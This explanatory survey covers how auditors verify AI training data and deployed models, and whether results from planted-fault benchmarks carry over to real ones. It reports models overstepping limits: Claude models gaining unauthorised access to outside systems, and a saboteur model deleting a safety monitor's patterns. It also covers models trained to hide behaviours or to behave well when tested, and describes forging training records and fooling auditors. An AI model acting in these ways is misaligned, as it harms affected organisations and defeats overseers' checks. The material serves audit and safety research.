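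There are too many possible instructions to try, so SALVE first uses gradients to find a list of numbers that works like an instruction. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. On number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced an instruction that named the right animal. A language model that suggested instructions and saw only their scores and some examples never did so in 20 runs. SALVE needs the starting model's weights, but having them is not enough. Six other methods that used the model's gradients to search for the wording directly also failed in every run. An earlier method that, like SALVE, has the model put the learned numbers into words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

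SALVE also worked on real preference data that the researchers had selected to make models flattering or malicious. For almost every model they tried, at least one run described the trait well enough for another language model to identify it. With randomly chosen data, SALVE almost always produced generic instructions.

The method found the teacher's animal even in data that had no visible effect on the student, so a positive result shows only that a trait is present in the data. An auditor would still have to test the finished model to learn whether it had acquired the trait. Hu and colleagues tested only data built to carry a trait, and they warn that one short instruction may capture only a dataset's strongest effect.

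## How can an auditor check that the declared data and the tested model are the real ones?

All of these audits assume that the auditor's information is true. But the shop could have deleted the 40 conversations about late refunds before handing over its training data. It could also have connected the auditor's account to a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. So the auditor has to check both that the shop trained the model on the declared data and that customers get the same model as the auditor.

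### Repeating parts of the training

An auditor could check the first claim by repeating the whole training run and comparing the weights, but that costs as much as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to repeat only parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a later version for scientific work, has four steps:

1. The trainer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, with a list of the examples used in between.
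2. After each pass over the data, the trainer publishes a hash of these records. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the records.
3. A random draw decides which segments the trainer has to keep for checking.
4. The checker loads the weights from the start of a drawn segment, repeats the training on the declared examples, and compares the result with the saved end weights.

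When the checker repeats a segment that used only the declared data, the result should match the shop's except for small rounding differences. Suppose the shop's fine-tuning had 100 segments and the checker repeats ten, chosen at random. If the shop used undeclared conversations in 20 segments, the checker has a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of those segments. If the shop put all the undeclared conversations in one segment, the chance is only 10 percent, and a few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor.

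A forger can also invent checkpoints whose errors fall within the allowance for rounding. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes forged records that, in some cases, had smaller errors than honest ones and took less time to make than real training takes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents forgeries that take less computation and work even if the checker changes the test's settings. It concludes that nobody can build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

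Those forgeries were meant to claim credit for a stolen model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince a checker of which data produced a model, and adds two safeguards. First, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Second, the checker tests whether each checkpoint predicts recently used examples unusually well, because models temporarily overfit to what they have just trained on. These checks caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time.

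The starting weights need checking too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first and then produce an honest record of further training on the declared data. If the developer started from an openly released model, the auditor can have someone confirm that the first checkpoint matches the release. This check doesn't show what data the released model was trained on.

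Whoever repeats the training needs the training examples and the intermediate weights. When a developer releases everything, as with OLMo 2, outsiders can repeat the training themselves. But *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) predicts that most developers will refuse to release this material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to run the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

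In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer's own machines repeat about 1 percent of the training steps, chosen at random, while training continues. At every step, their software also multiplies the weights by fixed matrices to get a much smaller set of numbers. It hashes these numbers and the step's examples, then adds the result to a chain in which each entry depends on the one before. An outsider only has to check the chain, which takes far less computation than training.

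Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed sequences in the training data, and detected nearly all changes large enough for the kinds of poisoning that earlier research had found effective. However, they spread their changes evenly over the run. If only the repeated steps can expose a change, an attacker who alters 250 steps has an 8 percent chance of escaping detection, while one who alters ten has a 90 percent chance. The guarantee also depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the checking program, so Liu and Sharma scramble its code to protect it. The checker needs at least the finished weights, so the shop's auditor could not use the method alone.

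### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For fine-tuning, the shop would publish fingerprints of its conversations and weights, then prove that each training step followed the declared program on the fingerprinted data. The auditor could compute a fingerprint of their own copy of the conversations and compare it with the published one. If the shop had removed 40 conversations from that copy, the fingerprints would not match.

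*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover writes the training step as equations in whole-number arithmetic. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum. Proving that a sum of 2ⁿ terms is right takes n short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial that must agree with the previous answer. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a prover with a wrong total will almost certainly fail one of them. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

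According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a valid proof shows, except with negligible probability, that the trainer didn't use examples from outside the permitted data, skip or reorder updates, or change the training settings. The proof keeps the examples secret.

The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, which for a model with 7 billion weights means allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory over one step. If the shop's fine-tuning took 1,000 steps of the size tested, the proof would take between 34 and 69 hours on one processor, which a company might accept for an important model. The approach is impractical for the first stage of training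 a large language model, because that stage is far longer and changes all the weights.

Proofs can also cover a single property of the training. VeriDP, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues review, proves that each step of DP-SGD limited the length of every example's gradient and added the declared noise. Such a proof could expose programming mistakes that privacy audits miss, although the largest model tested had only 11.2 million weights.

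*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training by having the developer prove the finished model's loss on text the auditor chooses. The developer must publish a fingerprint of the weights before seeing the text, because it could otherwise train the model to do well on that text. For 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

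This would give the shop's auditor reliable losses for canaries or for both versions of a watermarked text, even if the chat account returns only words. The losses may differ slightly from the original model's because the proof uses a copy with rounded weights. The proof doesn't directly show anything about the training data.

A verified training run can still produce a backdoored model, for example if the trainer tampered with the random numbers or if the declared data was already poisoned.

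### Trusted hardware

Verifying a computation is much faster with special chips than with a mathematical proof. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program and signs a statement about what it ran. As Xia and colleagues note, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more ambitious design, in which a separate security processor beside each AI chip records what the chip does. These records could include hashes of the training data. If they accounted for all the computing time, they could also show that a developer did not carry out some other training run. Making the processors secure against physical tampering could take several years.

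In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording the traffic of a whole data centre instead. Devices on the cables hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. They estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Both designs are for governments that want to verify international agreements, and are far more than the shop's auditor needs.

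### Traces of the training order

An auditor who can't obtain training records or proofs may be able to test the declared data using the model's outputs. Developers usually shuffle their data, and models remember later examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a model came from a particular training run. (A palimpsest is a manuscript with traces of older writing under the new.)

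They take a random sample of training examples xᵢ, each with its position tᵢ in the training order. For each one they calculate

log p_suspect(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ),

where the reference is an unrelated model that again corrects for easily predicted text. They then measure the rank correlation between these scores and the positions. As in the test on the order of a benchmark's questions, the shuffling makes the p-values valid whatever the data contains. The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1. If it is 0.01, a one-sided test needs about 27,000 examples for a p-value of 0.05.

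Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and found p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six. The three versions with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting the original training text. In one model with 7 billion weights, the order of the first pass over the data was still detectable after training on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, though detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

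The test also found an apparently false declaration. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model many researchers use to study training, was trained on a dataset without duplicates. Its outputs instead matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The auditor needs the ordered training data and preferably the model's token probabilities. The test also produced low p-values when the probabilities were estimated from predicted tokens. A developer who wants to keep most of its data secret could disclose the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia pages.

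Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for developers who suspect someone of copying their model. In an audit, the developer supplies the training order and may have a reason to cheat. It could take text that the finished model predicts well and claim to have trained on it last, which would create a correlation even if the model never trained on that text. Committing to the random seed and the data before training, as in proof of training data, would prevent this.

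Additions are harder to detect. If the shop deleted 40 conversations from the auditor's copy, the other 49,960 would still show the right order. Liu and Sharma make the same objection to the overfitting check from Choi and colleagues, which detected added data poorly in their experiments.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the checker needs | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
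| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time and 11% more memory | Starting state, finished weights and the chain of records | May miss changes to a few steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the training time | Fingerprints and the proof | Too slow for full training runs |
| Training-order test | 12 billion weights | Usually 100,000 to 5 million tokens of queries | Ordered data and preferably token probabilities | Does not detect added data |

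### Comparing the auditor's model with the customers' model

Even if the shop proves how it trained a model, it may be running a different one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether two sources of text are the same model. The shop's auditor could send the same prompts from the audit account and from ordinary customer accounts, several times each. Let k(x, x′) be the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. The test calculates

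MMD² = (average k between audit replies) + (average k between customer replies) − 2 × (average k between an audit reply and a customer reply).

If both accounts reach the same model, replies from different accounts are as similar as replies from the same account, so the result is close to zero. To see how large a value could occur by chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "audit" and "customer" many times and repeats the calculation after each shuffle.

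With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected changes such as fine-tuning, watermarking and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) with a median power of 77.4 percent. Gao and colleagues then compared commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services gave significantly different outputs.

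The test is weaker against some substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for smaller models the test's power to detect quantization was always below 20 percent and usually close to 5 percent. If a provider sends only a tenth of customers' messages to a different model, the MMD is a tenth as large as with a full substitution, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many samples. The test can also raise false alarms, because honest providers use different software to run the same model. It would probably miss a difference that appears only after a rare trigger.

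Proving which model produced each reply would avoid these problems. If the shop published a fingerprint of its model, the auditor and the customers could check that their replies came from the same weights. Many systems for doing this are still slow. One that Xia and colleagues review produces 86 to 174 tokens a minute with small models. They also list a commercial system, Attestable, with a reported speed of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. These speeds are not directly comparable because the systems differ in their security levels and other settings.

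### Developers who recognize the auditor

Comparing accounts works only if the developer can't tell which customers are working with the auditor. Some audits have no secret accounts, so the developer knows which questions come from the auditor. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that shows the auditor a fair model and then switches to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses, and the company is aware of this.

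*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) examines whether knowing the task helps the auditor notice such tricks. A model counts as fair if it approves the same share of requests from two groups. The auditor has an idea of what answers an honest model might give and rejects any that seem implausible. If the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that are both plausible and fair, so the auditor's knowledge of the task gives no protection.

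An auditor with secret labelled examples has a better chance of detecting manipulation. Suppose the shop's auditor asks about 100 refund requests from each of two groups, and the model would approve 60 from one group and 40 from the other. To hide the gap, the shop has to change at least 20 of the 200 answers. If the original answers were all correct, at least 10 percent of the answers will then disagree with the auditor's labels. The auditor can detect this if honest models for this task make fewer mistakes. But if honest models are often wrong in 15 percent of cases, the changes may pass as ordinary errors. And if the correct decisions would treat the groups equally, then according to the theory the auditor has no chance of detecting the best manipulation.

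Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on census data and celebrity photographs, using 100 to 5,000 queries. Companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognize smiling, the gap a company could hide fell almost to zero as queries increased, because good models make few mistakes on it. In the other three settings, companies could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor used.

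The shop knows what is in its 50,000 conversations, so they are a poor defence against this kind of cheating. The auditor would do better to collect refund decisions directly from customers and keep them secret. Neither source helps if the shop behaves honestly during the audit and changes its model the next day.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The shop's auditor also wants to know about the earlier training of the general-purpose model, but may have only its public summary. The European Commission's template for these summaries has sections on the model, the sources of its data and how the developer processed the data. The developer reports the amount of text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type. Private datasets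 from other companies usually need only a general description. The developer must also state whether it used conversations with its users and name any commercially available models that generated training data.

Early public summaries of training content varied widely in quality. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points. The Apertus summary scored 93 percent for transparency, and the Phi-4 document scored 33 percent.

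Many more summaries have appeared since enforcement began in August. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Several small open projects earned top grades for transparency, while summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta received a C+ or C. The lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (August 2026) reported that most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, without giving the version. It also found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for the main ones.

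OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes private data from other companies as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". The summary for GPT-5.2 has the same description with only the model's name changed, so an auditor can't use the descriptions to tell how the two models' private data differs. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is even less detailed. It covers the company's models together and gives the size of its datasets as "trillions of tokens".

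These documents give an auditor only the lowest grade of data knowledge. They include no random sample, training order or fingerprint, so the auditor can't carry out any of the checks on training described above. The Commission's AI Office can fine a developer for an inadequate summary, but it does not check whether the developer used particular works.

The EU AI Office can get more information than the public. Since August it has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If it can use these powers to obtain training records or ordered samples, it could test a developer's declaration instead of relying on it.

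## Do results on planted models carry over to ordinary ones?

An auditor who has verified both the data and the model still has to choose a method for finding faults, and most published success rates for these methods come from planted models. If a method found 58 percent of the faults in a benchmark of planted models, the shop would want to know whether the method has a 58 percent chance of finding a fault in its refund model.

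Let d(f) be the chance that the method finds a fault f. If the benchmark's makers plant f with probability Q(f), the benchmark measures

Σ Q(f) d(f).

If a faulty deployed model has the fault f with probability P(f), the chance of finding its fault is

Σ P(f) d(f).

The two sums are sure to match only if deployed models have faults in the same proportions as the benchmark, or if the method finds every fault equally often. The first condition fails because developers don't choose their models' faults from a researcher's list. Researchers can check the second by planting faults in several ways and comparing how often the method finds each kind.

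### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* makes that comparison possible. Its main set has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours range from flattering every user to quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. An automated questioner then tried to extract confessions. The researchers trained some models on rewritten answers that left the confession out. They trained the rest on the original confessions too, as examples of what to avoid, and these models were more secretive.

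The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Auditors using ordinary chat found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another language model write many openings for the target to continue as raw text, outside the chat format. Its success rate was 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups of models trained on documents, which leaves an average of about 31 percent for those trained on demonstrations. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of models in the benchmark.

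The models hardest to audit were trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confession. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse. Success also depended on which behaviour was planted. Ordinary chat uncovered a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

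The scoring was also generous. An auditor who submitted the same ten guesses every time, without asking any questions, would score 36 percent if five of them matched behaviours on the list. The real auditor did use evidence, since its success depended on its tools. But a client who received ten suspicions about each model would have to check all ten.

Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. A clean model would also have received ten guesses. One tool, which adjusted the target's activations to make it more honest, often led models to falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The researchers also did not remove Llama's own oddities, so a guess they marked as wrong may have described a real fault.

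### Traces of narrow training

Planted faults may be easier to find because researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning a model on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* demonstrates this with 33 planted models. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts, averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated the averages into words. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats.

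An AI agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that relied on chat alone did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes internally whatever the input. When they removed the traces, the models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text. The broad training that turns a language model into a general assistant left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, but it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

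Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The most realistic method altered some of the model's original training data instead of adding a separate final stage.

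Tools that read a model's internals often did worse on models made with this realistic method. They usually did much worse on 96 other models that had learned a habit by imitating the answers of a different kind of model. But the ranking of the training methods, from easiest to hardest to read, changed from one habit to another, and adding an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide a habit. A summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* therefore recommends against treating the result from any one planted model as meaningful by itself.

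An auditor without the weights can't use these tools, but may face a similar problem. The best query tool in *AuditBench* succeeded mostly on models trained on thousands of documents describing their own faults, probably because those models readily continue a text in the style of the documents. Few ordinary models have had such training, so the tool may work less well on them.

### Are planted faults harder or easier to find?

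People who build planted models reply that some planted models are worst cases, meant to be harder to deal with than any real model, so a method that works on them should also work in practice. *Three types of model organism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes these from models meant to resemble real failures and counts *AuditBench* among the worst cases.

One commenter objected that just hoping the planted case is harder is a poor approach to security. The post's author replied that researchers should have good reason to believe that it is harder.

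The disagreement is about whether planted faults are harder to find than real ones. Success on planted faults carries over to real ones if the planted faults are at least as hard to find, and failure carries over if they are at least as easy. The *AuditBench* models are unusually hard to audit in one respect, because researchers trained them to resist questioning, and probably unusually easy in another, because their training was so narrow. So neither a high score nor a low score on them necessarily carries over to ordinary models.

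Some commercial models resemble planted models more closely. *Narrow finetuning is different* urges caution in applying results from narrow fine-tuning elsewhere, but notes that some companies let customers fine-tune and deploy models for narrow purposes. The shop's model is one example, because all 50,000 of its conversations concern customer service. Research on narrowly trained models is a better guide to what the shop's fine-tuning did than to faults in the general-purpose model underneath.

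Critics of current planted models mostly want better ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for making them more natural. The researchers who found the readable traces are still optimistic about planted models built under harder and more realistic conditions.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic audits its models before release, and in January 2026 it published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a blind test of a lighter version of that audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide what they were doing. The test also included two benign versions.

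An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does similar work in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly. Bowman put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

The automated agent alone would have missed two of the saboteurs. It almost always recorded their sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts but left it out of its overall reports, and the two saboteurs' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In one, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and responded by deleting the patterns that the monitor searched for.

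Five models are too few to give precise rates. At 95 percent confidence, the true detection rate for such saboteurs could be as low as 37 percent, because an audit with that rate would still catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The false positive rate could be as high as 78 percent, because an audit with that rate would still clear two out of two benign models about 5 percent of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

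The audit is unlikely to be that bad in both ways at once, because it would then have classified all five models correctly only one time in 400. But showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of such saboteurs would require it to catch 59 out of 59, and showing that it flags at most 1 percent of benign models would require it to clear 299 out of 299.

Testing more models of the same kind would narrow these limits but would not show how well the audit works on other kinds. The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The saboteurs misbehaved openly, sometimes in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, and the agent could read their private reasoning and write the beginning of their answers. The two benign models also made the test harder in one way, because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells and the saboteurs therefore stood out less. Treutlein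 and colleagues expect much more difficulty with a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

As with the detector of poisoned conversations, the value of a flag depends on how common bad models are. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a serious hidden fault, and an audit detects 56.2 percent of such faults at a false positive rate of 1 percent, as the best-equipped auditor did in Egler and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuned models.

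| | Bad models | Good models | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 56 | 999 | 1,055 |
| Passed | 44 | 98,901 | 98,945 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 5 percent of the flagged models are bad. Among the models that pass, about one in 2,260 is bad, compared with one in 1,000 before the audit.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR/FPR

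odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 56, and a pass multiplies them by 0.44. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a fault, even though most flagged models are good, while a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is good. A developer who can investigate further would find more than half of the bad models by examining only the flagged ones, which are about 1 percent of the total.

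Reducing false positives is the better way to make a flag more reliable. If the audit caught every bad model but kept its 1 percent false positive rate, a flag would be right only 9 percent of the time. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent at the original detection rate would raise this to 36 percent. To make a pass much more reassuring, the audit has to miss fewer bad models. With 99 percent detection and a 1 percent false positive rate, about one passed model in 99,000 would be bad.

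These figures assume that the rates carry over. If the audit finds ordinary faults only half as often as planted ones, a pass lowers the risk to about one in 1,380. If it flags models with ordinary faults no more often than good models, neither a flag nor a pass changes the odds. The false positive rate is also uncertain, and if it is 5 percent, only about 1 percent of flagged models are faulty. The starting risk of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure.

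### Faults that nobody planted

Faults that arise in ordinary training have no list of right answers to check an audit against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

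Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident only while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic was searching for one kind of misbehaviour that it already knew about. Since nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, nobody can calculate what share of them an audit finds.

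In a separate exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Both sets of tests ran without the security safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so this rate does not describe ordinary use. The result shows that a fault can be common in one setting and hardly noticeable elsewhere.

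Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both tendencies in earlier reports, but the incidents still happened. An auditor in *AuditBench* succeeds by naming the planted tendency, so a detection score doesn't measure whether the auditor can foresee where a known tendency will do damage.

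An ordinary fault may also have no obvious source in the training data. A planted fault usually comes from a dataset made to produce it, which an auditor with access to the dataset can read. By contrast, the business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest was meant to be useful.

Some planted models are more like ordinary ones. *Three types of model organism* uses the word "natural" for models that researchers make by changing a realistic training process and seeing what goes wrong, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The researchers choose the change but do not directly train in the broad fault that results. A detection rate measured on such models would probably be a better guide to ordinary ones, though it would still depend on which changes the researchers tried.

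### Planted models in developers' risk reports

Developers already use audits as evidence that their models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Part of the evidence was that audits before release had not found sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues ran their test with saboteurs to see how reliable such audits are.

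Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more elaborate argument. One of its claims is that severe misalignment that is present in most situations and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". It gives four supporting reasons:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the particular way the company trained the current models
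- the results of its alignment assessment

Evidence from deliberately misaligned models fits most naturally under the second reason, to which Anthropic gives less weight than the overall claim. It concludes from that experience only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. If models recognised tests and behaved well in them, both the current assessment and those of earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also says that misalignment confined to particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

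METR has reviewed several of these reports. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of one on Claude Opus 4.6. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

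Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

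Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for the audits, because a model that can't do catastrophic harm is safe in this sense whether or not an audit would find its faults. As models become more capable, developers will be less able to rely on this inability and will need more evidence that their audits can find faults nobody planted.
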